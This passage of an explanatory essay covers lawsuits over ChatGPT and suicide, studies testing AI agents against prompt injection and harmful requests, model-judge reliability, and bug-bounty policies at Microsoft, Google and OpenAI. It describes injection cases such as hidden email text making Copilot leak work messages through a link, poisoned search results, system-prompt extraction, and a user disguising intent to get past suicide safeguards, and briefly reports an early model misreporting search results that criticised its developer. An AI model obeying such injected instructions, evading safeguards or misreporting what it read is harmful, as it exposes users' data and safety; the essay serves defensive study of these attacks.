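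Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called this response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam. The amended complaint quotes exchanges in which Adam appears to state his intentions openly. He may have done so in some conversations and disguised his intentions in others. OpenAI says the family's excerpts leave out important context. PC Gamer reports that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check how often he disguised what he meant.

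In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined the case with 11 others for joint handling, over the Raines' opposition, and paused all 12 until a trial judge was appointed. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, including one from Mathias Habib's family, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as learning whether the law could hold the company responsible, which was still an open question.

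### Misuse, consent and foreseeable harm

OpenAI's argument also has merit in other cases. A user who accepts a company's rules, breaks them and hides the purpose of a request makes harm much harder to prevent. The company cannot investigate everyone who claims to be writing a novel. If it were held responsible every time such a deception worked, it might also refuse novelists, nurses and worried parents. Much of the information is available elsewhere, and competent adults are free to take risks with their own health. Security practice is broadly similar, since companies that pay outsiders to report flaws often exclude attacks that affect only the researcher's own session.

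OpenAI has made a related argument about users who harm others. In October 2026, it asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argues chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product.

That last point matters because US product-liability law generally requires manufacturers to allow for misuse that they could reasonably foresee. A maker of household chemicals knows that some children will open the bottle, so a warning on the label may not excuse it for leaving off a child-resistant cap. The families want courts to apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Some of them argued in their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court that human-like mannerisms were "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable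 users". Eight US states made a similar case in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

OpenAI would find it hard to show that nobody could have foreseen people in distress asking a chatbot about suicide. Its *Usage policies* (2025) forbid using its services to promote or facilitate self-harm. These policies took effect after Adam's death, but the company says he broke an earlier ban. A company that bans a use presumably expects some people to attempt it. OpenAI could still argue that it did not foresee the particular way he got past the safeguards, or that the safeguards were reasonable for the risk it knew about. The families would also have to prove that the chatbot's replies caused the deaths.

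Consent is a weaker defence than misuse in these cases. Adam Raine and Mathias Habib were minors, and a suicidal crisis can impair an adult's judgement too. Wan was an adult, but nobody can properly consent to a risk they have been misinformed about, and she was allegedly reassured when she raised doubts. Suzanne Adams could not have consented to anything her son typed. Consent is a stronger defence when a competent adult asks about a risky sport, gets accurate information and goes ahead.

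Even when a company can foresee a harm, it may be unclear how much it must do to prevent it. Wan's parents argue that OpenAI already knew how to build a firm limit. Its published rules for model behaviour do not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice carries less weight, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The Raines made a similar comparison with self-harm in their original complaint.

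The comparison shows that OpenAI was willing to set firm limits, but medical advice is harder to limit. Software can compare a reply with a copyrighted text, but the same answer about a medicine may help one patient and endanger another. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and a ban on all advice about prescriptions would leave many of them worse off. A narrower rule against helping users plan to stop an anti-seizure drug without their prescriber would block far less useful advice, and it would have covered the schedule that Wan allegedly received.

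The clinic could adopt such a rule without waiting for the courts. Its terms of use might affect who pays after a death, but they would do little to protect the patient in case 3, who may never have read them.

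## Testing one agent for attacks and for harmful content

A clinic that adopts a rule about medicines still has to check whether its assistant follows it, both when patients ask ordinary questions and when someone tries to manipulate the answers. Researchers usually test for attacks and for harmful content separately. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI-security company Lakera, ran both kinds of test on one agent in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*.

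### A research assistant with test points inside

The agent was NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant. A user uploads documents and asks for a report on a topic. The assistant turns the request into search queries, searches the documents and the web, and writes a first summary. It then runs more searches, revises the summary, and formats it as a report. These steps always happen in the same order. The assistant can search but cannot send messages or change anything, so the study could not test for a harmful tool call like the one in case 1.

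It is hard to learn much by testing such an agent only from the outside. If a tester plants a poisoned document and the report comes out clean, the model may have resisted the attack, or the search may never have found the document. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the attacker's text directly into the search results. In other tests they put the attack in the user's request. They measured the effect on the first summary, the revised summary and the final report. Their scores for retrieved material therefore measure what happens after the agent retrieves a poisoned document, not how often it would retrieve one.

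They wrote 22 scenarios, each with a goal for the attacker and a way to score it. The attack was in the user's request in eight scenarios and in retrieved material in the other 14. The assistant had 43 papers on cystic fibrosis for the medical scenarios and 92 documents, mainly company reports, for the financial ones. Testers wrote the first attacks by hand, and Lakera's software generated variations, for a total of 21 attacks per scenario. Because a model can respond differently to the same text, they ran each attack five times. This produced 2,310 runs (22 × 21 × 5) and, with three measurements per run, 6,930 scores.

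The scores range from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for a complete success. A program could score some scenarios by searching for a particular string, such as a phishing link. For 17 scenarios, a model (GPT-4.1) read the text and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. In one scenario, the attacker wanted the report to include links containing the user's email address and ID. Links with these details filled in scored 1, and links with unfilled placeholders scored 0.5.

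### How the risk changed along the workflow

| Where the attack entered | Mean risk score, first summary | Mean risk score, final report |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Retrieved material | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks in the user's request stayed just as strong, but attacks in retrieved material lost more than half their strength. The paper reports reductions of 68% and 65% from the last two steps, but reductions that large would have left a score of about 0.04. The percentages make sense if they are the shares of risk that remained after each step, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17.

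Ghosh and colleagues describe the rise from 0.42 to 0.44 as amplification, but a difference of 0.02 is too small to support that. When people scored 99 of the final reports, their average was 0.30 and the model judge's was 0.27, so the judge's error was larger than the rise. A safer conclusion is that the later steps did nothing to remove a harmful request. Scores for the four scenarios about making methamphetamine stayed near 0.6 at all three points.

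The assistant withstood every attack in only three scenarios. In one, the attacker tried to make it copy an injected instruction from step to step, and in another, to extract its system prompt. The third is the closest to case 2, because the attacker used retrieved text to try to corrupt the medical facts in a report. The assistant's resistance there is reassuring after the 94% success rate that Lee and colleagues found for injected medical advice, but this research assistant had dozens of genuine papers on the same disease to compare with the false claims. A clinic assistant that opens a single page about back pain may have nothing to compare it with.

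### Entry point and kind of harm

These averages seem to show that an agent is better protected against web pages than against its own users. But the two groups of scenarios also had different goals:

| Attacker's goal | Scenarios using the user's request | Scenarios using retrieved material |
|---|---|---|
| Information on making methamphetamine | 4 | 0 |
| Personal data or the system prompt | 3 | 0 |
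| A different role for the assistant | 1 | 1 |
| Biased advice or false facts | 0 | 4 |
| Links, malicious code or planted text | 0 | 6 |
| A refusal or an unfinished task | 0 | 3 |

Ghosh and colleagues say they focused mainly on safety when the attack came from the user, because users are unlikely to steal their own data. The entry point and the kind of harm therefore vary together, so the averages cannot show which one made the difference. Even the one goal that appears in both columns involved different roles, a trading bot in one and a legal assistant in the other.

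Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the entry point has no effect at all, harmful content always scores 0.5 in the final report, and every other goal scores 0.1. Seven of the eight user scenarios involve harmful content if we include the requests for personal data and the trading bot, and so do four of the 14 scenarios with retrieved material. The averages would be

User's request: (7 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.45

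Retrieved material: (4 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1) / 14 = 0.21

These are close to the real figures of 0.44 and 0.17, even though the calculation assumes that the entry point makes no difference.

The kind of harm cannot be the whole explanation either, because the two scenarios that planted false facts in retrieved material involved harmful content but scored comparatively low. Whether the attacker's goal fits the report's topic may also matter. If a user asks for a report on making methamphetamine, the agent tries to improve a report on that subject at every later step. An unrelated link in a summary of cystic fibrosis research is easier to edit out. If this explanation is right, advice to take ibuprofen for a sore back might survive several rounds of revision because it answers the patient's question.

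The clinic could separate the effect of the entry point from the effect of the kind of harm by testing the same goals through both entry points. It would try to obtain a patient's record through the patient's message and then through a web page, and try to elicit the ibuprofen recommendation in the same two ways. It could then compare the results for one goal across both entry points, and for both goals at one entry point.

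### Defending the same assistant against harmful requests

In a second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues tried to stop the research assistant from writing harmful reports. They put all the attacks in the user's request, with 200 in each of 11 categories, such as illegal weapons, hate and unauthorised advice. A model wrote the requests, phrasing harmful topics in the language of a real scientific field. One request was for an analysis of how the supposed genetic inferiority of some racial groups leads to brain disease, along with policies to restrict those groups' healthcare.

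The researchers added safety rules to the prompts for the first two steps and used a guard model, a small model that detects unsafe text, to check the last step. Together these defences cut the success rate of the 2,200 attacks from 24.0% to 3.7%. The assistant completed nearly as many tasks as before, with a small delay. Personal data and unauthorised advice remained among the weaker categories. That is a concern for a clinic, because much of its assistant's job depends on distinguishing permitted advice from unauthorised advice.

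The 24.0% starting rate is much lower than the methamphetamine scores of about 0.6, although both describe harmful requests to the same undefended agent. But the attacks in the first experiment were tailored by specialists to a single topic, and the average included half marks for partial successes. An agent's content-safety score depends on the attacks used to test it.

The defence experiments also don't show whether the guard model would catch dangerous advice from a retrieved document. The researchers tested that model only against harmful requests from users. In the first experiment, they tested a different defence, a prompt rule against unrelated links and phrases, only against retrieved material.

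### Average and worst-case results

The rule about links halved the average risk in the four scenarios where the researchers tried it, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in each scenario. The researchers did not measure whether the rule made ordinary reports worse.

The average success rate is a reasonable estimate of the risk from attackers who are not targeting this agent, such as those behind the mass-produced injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. Someone who targets the clinic can try 21 texts on the assistant and plant only the one that works. If 20 of them always fail and one always succeeds, the average success rate is 4.8%, but this attacker succeeds every time.

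Worst-case results can mislead in the other direction, because they get worse with more testing. If each run independently had a 1% chance of success, the 105 runs of a scenario would produce at least one success 65% of the time. The finding that attacks succeeded at least once in 19 of the 22 scenarios therefore partly reflects how often the researchers tried. A better measure of the worst case would be the success rate of the strongest attack over many fresh runs. Five runs per attack give only a rough estimate of that rate.

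### Repeated attempts

AI developers often report how the success rate of attacks rises with the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, it rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after 100. Narisetty and colleagues describe these as results for coding agents, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a more general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card for the model, which describes the company's tests, lists much lower rates for coding: at most 0.7% after one attempt and 17.5% after 200.

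Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked against several models. The benchmark counts competing goals, prohibited content, prohibited actions and breaches of confidentiality, so a single success rate can combine harmful content with harmful actions.

The rate rose more slowly than it would have if the attempts had been independent. One reason is that some targets are easier than others. If each target has its own probability p of giving way on any attempt, the overall success rate after k attempts is

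1 − mean of (1 − p)ᵏ

With more than one attempt, this is always lower than the rate would be if every target had the average p, because attacks on the easy targets succeed early and further attempts on them add nothing to the total.

A simple model comes close to the reported figures. Suppose the attacks never succeed against 37% of targets and succeed on 7.5% of attempts against the other 63%. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten (the reported rate was 33.6%) and 63% after a hundred. The model's two parameters were set using the reported rates after one and a hundred attempts, so only the rate after ten tests it, and other mixtures of targets could fit as well. But the model shows that a 63% success rate after a hundred attempts could mean that these attacks are certain to succeed eventually against most targets and never succeed against the rest.

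Attempts can also resemble each other, so a hundred of them may test only a few ideas. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on researchers who trained a small model separately on attacks found by two automated tools, to teach it to resist them. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection did worse, failing in up to 19 of 40 difficult test cases, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks.

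Percentages can also obscure how few targets a developer tested. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer, the attack success rate against the older Sonnet 4.5 after 200 attempts was 85.7% without extra safeguards and 92.9% with them. Every 200-attempt figure in that test is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests there were only 14 targets. If so, the two rates differ by one target, and the safeguards probably did not make the model more vulnerable.

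Newer models do much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July 2026 results on a different benchmark:

| Model | Success after one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |

If attempts had been independent, repetition would have raised the attacker's success rate to about 3% for Opus 5 and 7% for Opus 4.8, but the measured rates were again lower. These results are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the attacks and targets differ. The system card for Opus 5 also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, this result would be compatible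 with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers will look for scenarios that the testers missed. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of newer Anthropic models, reports a further improvement against indirect injection.

### How far to trust a model judge

Most of these success rates depend on a model's judgement. Ghosh and colleagues checked 99 reports and found that GPT-4.1 gave the same score as people on 76.8% of them. The two scores were within half a point of each other on 98%, so for about two reports one score was a complete success and the other a complete failure. GPT-4.1 scored 14.1% of the reports lower than people did and 9.1% higher. Errors of this size matter little when risk falls from 0.38 to 0.17, but they make small differences between agents unreliable.

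In the experiment on harmful requests, three candidate judges agreed only 66% of the time. The researchers chose the one with the fewest false alarms in a sample they had checked by hand. They did not use guard models as judges, because a guard model was one of the defences. This reduced the circularity Rando and colleagues warned about, where a judge shares the blind spots of the defence it is grading.

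Raw agreement can look better than it is. If two graders each mark 20% of replies as harmful at random, they will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, used kappa to compare their benchmark's judge with a consensus of human graders. The benchmark tests injections against agents that work through a computer's command line. A single model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.53 and tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models from different companies scored 0.92. A clinic could reasonably use a committee too, since the expense of running two more judges is small compared with the harm of being wrong about which attacks succeeded.

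Nguyen and colleagues also used fixed checks for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed password. These checks sometimes ranked models differently from the single judge. By the judge's assessment, attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 20.9% against the older Qwen2.5-14B. The fixed checks gave rates of 19.6% and 14.6%, respectively. Neither ranking is simply a mistake, because the judge assessed whether the injection had influenced the agent, while the checks tested for particular traces.

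### What four benchmarks count as failure

Even a perfect judge would give different results on different benchmarks, because the benchmarks define failure differently. In AgentDojo, an attacker places instructions in the results of the agent's tools, and the agent fails the security test if it carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmark also measures whether the agent finishes the user's task, so an agent cannot do well by refusing to work.

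In AgentHarm, the user asks the agent for something harmful, and the agent should refuse. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) explains that it measures how much harm an agent does in completing tasks, not whether an injection succeeds. Munirathinam tested three injection detectors on AgentHarm and found them unsuited to it. A plain request for help with a crime may not contain an injection.

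OS-Harm tests agents that operate a desktop computer. It covers deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and harmful mistakes the agent makes without being provoked, and a model judges whether the agent behaved safely. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark tests chat models, comparing how often they give unsafe replies to plain requests and to the same requests turned into jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Who causes the problem | What counts as failure | Closest clinic case |
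|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | A third party | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | 1, records sent out |
| AgentHarm | The user | The agent completes a harmful task | None |
| OS-Harm | The user, a third party or nobody | The agent behaves unsafely on a computer | 1 and 5, exceeded permissions |
| MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark | The user | Jailbreaks produce more unsafe replies than plain requests | 3, request in disguise |

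An agent can therefore score well on one benchmark and badly on another. One that obeys every user and ignores every instruction in a web page could do very well on AgentDojo and very badly on AgentHarm. In the MLCommons comparison, a model can be safer than another on both plain requests and jailbreaks and still have a larger gap between the two. A model that gives unsafe replies to 40% of plain requests and 45% of jailbreaks has a gap of five percentage points, while one that goes from 1% to 15% has a gap of 14.

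None of the four was designed to test whether a poisoned page makes an agent give a patient dangerous medical advice. AgentDojo places attacks in content the agent reads, but it mainly evaluates the agent's actions. The MLCommons benchmark evaluates replies, but the manipulation is in the user's request. The medical studies by Lee and colleagues and by Lee, Jang and Choi come closer to case 2, though they tested models' answers rather than complete agents with tools.

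### Separate scores and joint tests

Nguyen and colleagues complain that recent safety benchmarks for agents "conflate indirect injection with other failure modes". Users of such a benchmark cannot trace a weakness to where the harmful text entered. Suppose the clinic's assistant gave dangerous advice in 10% of tests. If the tests mixed poisoned pages, disguised requests and ordinary questions, the clinic could not tell from that number whether to filter web pages, strengthen refusals or improve the assistant's medical knowledge.

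Their defence tests support the complaint. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable, injections succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence and about 44% with either of two guard models designed for chat safety. Explicit instructions to ignore injections reduced the rate to 14.3%. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, a guard model combined with prompt rules had stopped most of the harmful requests. A clinic that saw only a combined score might install a guard model and assume it also protected against poisoned pages.

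Separate tests can miss harm that a defence causes elsewhere. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found two cases in which the model left out something important it had read. In one, it misreported fictional search results that criticised the company's safety work. Anthropic concluded that the most likely cause was its work to make the model resist prompt injection. A test that only checked whether the model had obeyed the search results would have counted this as a success. In a clinic, the same side effect could lead an assistant to ignore a genuine warning on a web page.

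An attack on an agent's actions may also depend on what it tells the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which an attack also had to meet conditions on the agent's final response, such as hiding what had happened from the user. Attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. If the assistant in case 1 leaks a record and then tells the patient, the clinic can at least respond. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, even though the judge marked 26.3% of those runs as compromised. Many users would have received the work they asked for and had little reason to investigate.

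The complaint about mixed benchmarks is about how they report results, and a joint test can avoid that problem. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 covers malicious use and prompt injection under one heading, agentic safety, but as separate evaluations. The clinic could go further and score both kinds of harm in the same run. It might plant a page containing a request for the patient's record and a recommendation to take ibuprofen, then record whether the assistant leaked the record, what it advised, and whether it mentioned the suspicious text. Repeating the question with a clean page would show which failures the attack had caused, and repeating it with a true warning on the page would show whether the defences made the assistant ignore good information.

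The clinic should run these tests on the finished assistant, not only on the model inside it. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own test software and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, where only 102 succeeded again. The commercial tools gave the models a different set of controls, which changed most of the results.

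## How companies sort reports into vulnerabilities and content issues

Some failures will get past the clinic's tests, and a patient or an outside researcher may be the first to notice them. Under a long-established practice in the software industry, the researcher reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it, and one or both then publish the details. Many companies encourage this with a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports and sets out in advance which flaws qualify.

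Staff first triage each report. They check that the programme covers the flaw, try to reproduce it, make sure nobody has already reported it, rate its severity, and pass it to a team that can fix it. For AI products, they also decide whether the report describes a security vulnerability or a content issue, the companies' term for a report about what a model said. A vulnerability gets a severity rating, often earns a reward, and may enter the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), where other companies can learn from it. A content issue usually goes to a different team and earns no reward.

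### A report about an email summary

The process worked well for a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, the security company Permiso's account of its own discovery, describes an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When the recipient asked Copilot to summarize the email, the summary could end with a fake security alert and a link. In some tests, Copilot also looked up the recipient's recent work messages and put their contents into the link, so clicking it could have sent them to the attacker.

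Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days, finished rolling out a fix on 11 March, and published a CVE entry the next day. Its engineers had traced part of the problem to how some versions of the software displayed text and handled links, so they had something specific to repair.

The entry classifies the flaw as information disclosure. According to STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026), its official score rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as low. Permiso had stressed a different danger, that people trust a warning in Copilot's summary more than the same warning in an email. An attack that only added false text to the summary would have been harder to classify under Microsoft's rules.

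### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft's engineers rate the severity of flaws with a table called a bug bar. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to it for machine learning. The supplement covered only deliberate attacks, although the research behind it also dealt with accidents. It included attacks that made a model misclassify something without giving the attacker access to anything. Microsoft (2023) then added AI categories to the bug bar itself so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss severity in the same terms.

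In its classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets the attacker do:

| What the attacker can do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data or act on their behalf, with no interaction from that user | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the user does something such as clicking | Important |
| Manipulate the generated output | None; the entry reads "Content-related issue" |

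Microsoft assesses content issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI. Its bounty for Copilot pays only for flaws rated Moderate or higher, so content issues, which are unrated, do not qualify. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also lists them among the submissions that typically earn nothing, along with injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Researchers can still report content issues through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm" as the impact. The programme's revision history runs to October 2026 and shows no change to these exclusions since September 2025.

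The classification has treated manipulated output as more serious when the attacker tampers with a model's training. Microsoft rated this Critical if the model's output went directly to other users. An attacker who trained such a model to recommend ibuprofen to patients on warfarin would therefore have created a Critical vulnerability, while one who used a web page to make it give the same advice would have caused a content issue. Reach may justify some of the difference, since a corrupted model can mislead all its users, while a web page can mislead only those whose assistants open it. But companies also disagree about how serious tampering with training is. Red Hat, which sells business software, rates a similar flaw as Low, although it may lead to wrong or malicious output.

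Microsoft's own threat researchers regard manipulated advice as an attack. In their study of "Summarize with AI" buttons, they warned that compromised assistants could give subtly biased health and finance recommendations without the user knowing. The buttons' prompts also left a lasting entry in the assistant's memory, which is easier to describe as damage to a system than a single bad answer is.

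### Google's 2023 criteria and 2025 programme

In 2023, Google excluded misleading or incorrect content that people generate in their own session, and gave jailbreaks as an example. It included injections into any tool whose response is used to make decisions that directly affect victims. Case 2 arguably qualifies under this wording, because the patient uses the assistant's response to decide what to take. Google may have been thinking of automated decisions, such as screening job applicants, but it did not specify that software has to make the decision.

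A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explained why the company excluded jailbreaks. They usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it can't easily tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be infeasible. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks do harm and that researchers had consistently asked for a wider scope.

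Google also described a problem that affects every kind of AI report. Because a model's responses vary, staff who fail to reproduce a flaw cannot tell whether the report is wrong or the flaw is rare. If a flaw appears once in a hundred attempts, they would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

In October 2025, Google moved its AI bounties into a separate programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what it covers, including attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment. Google pays for prompt injections that cause an action or a leak and excludes those that affect only content. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs: an injection that unlocks a door and one that emails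 a summary of someone's inbox to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, which is too broad for prompt injections.

Google's stated reason is that a bounty is the wrong format for content issues. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs people to each product's feedback function, which records details such as the model version and the user's context. Safety teams need these details to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the new programme and mentions no later change to its scope.

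### OpenAI's safety bounty

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for harms that do not count as conventional vulnerabilities. It runs alongside the company's security bounty, and staff can move reports between the two. One category covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or perform a harmful action. Another covers other potentially harmful actions by an agent, if the harm is plausible and material. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggestions for fixing them.

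OpenAI accepts a report of a hijack only if the attack works at least half the time. This spares its staff the problem that Google described, since five attempts have about a 97% chance of reproducing such an attack at least once. But the rule also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. If 10,000 people's agents open a page with an injection that works 10% of the time, about 1,000 agents will be hijacked.

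General jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and discrete steps would fix them. Someone reporting dangerous advice has the best chance of a reward under this clause, though it isn't guaranteed.

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in one narrow field. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got OpenAI's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, each in a new conversation. Only approved researchers could take part, and they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biological-risk bounty a permanent private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000.

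### Three clinic cases under three sets of rules

Suppose that each company's own assistant failed in the same way as the clinic's, and someone reported it:

| Case | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Records sent out | A vulnerability, rated Important or Critical | A vulnerability under both sets of rules | In scope if the attack works at least half the time |
| 2. Contraindicated drug | A content issue with no severity rating | Arguably in scope in 2023; probably a content issue since October 2025 | Uncertain; possible case by case |
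| 3. Request in disguise | A content issue | A content issue under both sets of rules | A jailbreak, so normally out of scope |

Case 1 counts as a vulnerability under every company's rules because a stranger obtains a patient's record. The only doubt is Microsoft's rating, which depends on whether the patient's question counts as interaction. Google would pay up to $15,000 for a leak of this kind from one of its main products.

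How companies classify case 2 depends partly on details that make no difference to the patient. Google might count the report as persistent manipulation if the poisoned page also made the assistant remember to recommend ibuprofen in future. All three companies would investigate a leak if the page also extracted the patient's name. A researcher who wants a response therefore has a reason to look for a leak, even when the advice is more dangerous.

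OpenAI's decision on case 2 would depend on whether a recommendation counts as a "harmful action" and whether the problem has a discrete fix. The drug-interaction check described earlier could be such a fix. A report that proposed it would have a better chance of being accepted as a vulnerability than one that only included a screenshot of the reply.

Case 3 fails almost every test because the patient is both the manipulator and the person at risk. Google's 2023 criteria also excluded answers to harmful questions if those answers were already available online, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return easily searchable information. These exclusions are reasonable for most misuse, but they work less well for someone in a crisis, who may be safer if the information takes longer to find.

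### What the policies of 264 vendors cover

The three companies have unusually detailed rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found no way to report a flaw, not even a contact address, at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

The researchers then counted how often those 48 policies put each kind of issue in or out of scope:

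| Issue | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but the counts and a later passage support 14%. More importantly, none of these percentages describes the industry as a whole. The 71% for prompt injection is ten favourable mentions out of 14, and those ten amount to less than 4% of the 264 companies. The 45% probably overstates how many companies want reports of bad advice, because "insecure output" can also mean a technical flaw, such as passing a model's text to other software without checking it.

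A company may accept a report of an AI flaw even if its policy does not mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules in its policy but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. A report of dangerous advice seems less likely to fit a policy written for ordinary software.

Companies were most willing to accept flaws described in terms of the security boundary they break. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data or actions put it in scope. GitHub similarly asks researchers who report flaws in its coding agent to show that the agent reached something outside its assigned project or that its changes skipped a required review. There is no equally clear boundary for advice.

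Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Content safety accounted for a large share of the incidents but less than half, although they write that it accounted for most. Discrimination and toxicity made up 26% and misinformation 15%, for a total of 41%. Another passage gives 47% for toxic content and false information.

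The incidents came from a public database that relies heavily on news reports. A chatbot's false statements make good news stories, while a company may fix a data leak quietly, so the database probably overstates the share of content problems. But only 5% of the 264 companies accepted reports about content safety, so the mismatch would remain even if the true share of content problems were half what the database shows.

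### Whether content flaws can be fixed one by one

In an earlier policy quoted by Piao and colleagues, OpenAI made the usual case for excluding content issues. It said that problems with a model's behaviour "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and that solving them usually takes substantial research. This is a good argument against paying for every example. A programmer can close a flaw by correcting a line of code, but retraining a model to refuse one wording may leave thousands of others that work. A bounty that paid for each wording would reward people for producing variations.

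The same is true of prompt injection, however, and companies pay for reports of it when it leads to a leak. Nobody can list all the emails that might mislead Copilot. Microsoft could still repair the flaw that Permiso found, partly because changes to how the software handles links can work against many wordings at once. The report was useful because it identified a clear harm and a place to intervene, and some content flaws have both. For example, a check on drug interactions would block the ibuprofen recommendation however the attacker phrased the page.

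The biological-risk bounties also show that a company can define a jailbreak precisely enough to pay people for finding one. OpenAI chose the questions in advance and required one prompt to work on all of them, which largely avoids arguments about what counts as a success. A health company could do the same for a narrow list of forbidden recommendations like the one described earlier, although the list would not cover most harmful replies.

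Critics object that people have nowhere to report real harm, which is almost true of the 96 companies with no reporting channel. It is an exaggeration for Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which all accept at least some reports about harmful content. But a person who reports dangerous advice often gets no reward, and without a CVE entry other companies may never hear about the problem. In-product feedback also works better for a patient, who can flag a reply while reading it, than for a pharmacist who sees the same reply on a printout and can't flag it.

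If the bounties were open to all content reports, anyone could earn money with a screenshot of a wrong answer, and staff might take longer to reach the report about warfarin. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes a surge of AI-generated vulnerability reports that led the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme, to pause submissions. Even before that surge, only about one in six reports to Google's AI bounty led to a change in a product.

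For content issues, Piao and colleagues recommend a dedicated channel for safety reports, monitoring of trends, and enough data sharing for outside researchers to study the harm. They do not ask companies to treat these issues as vulnerabilities. Their approach seems a better first step than paying for every report. A hundred reports of the same problem, each with a different wording, are a nuisance to a bounty programme, but a safety team can see from them that the assistant keeps recommending the same drug to the wrong patients.

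### What the standard severity score leaves out

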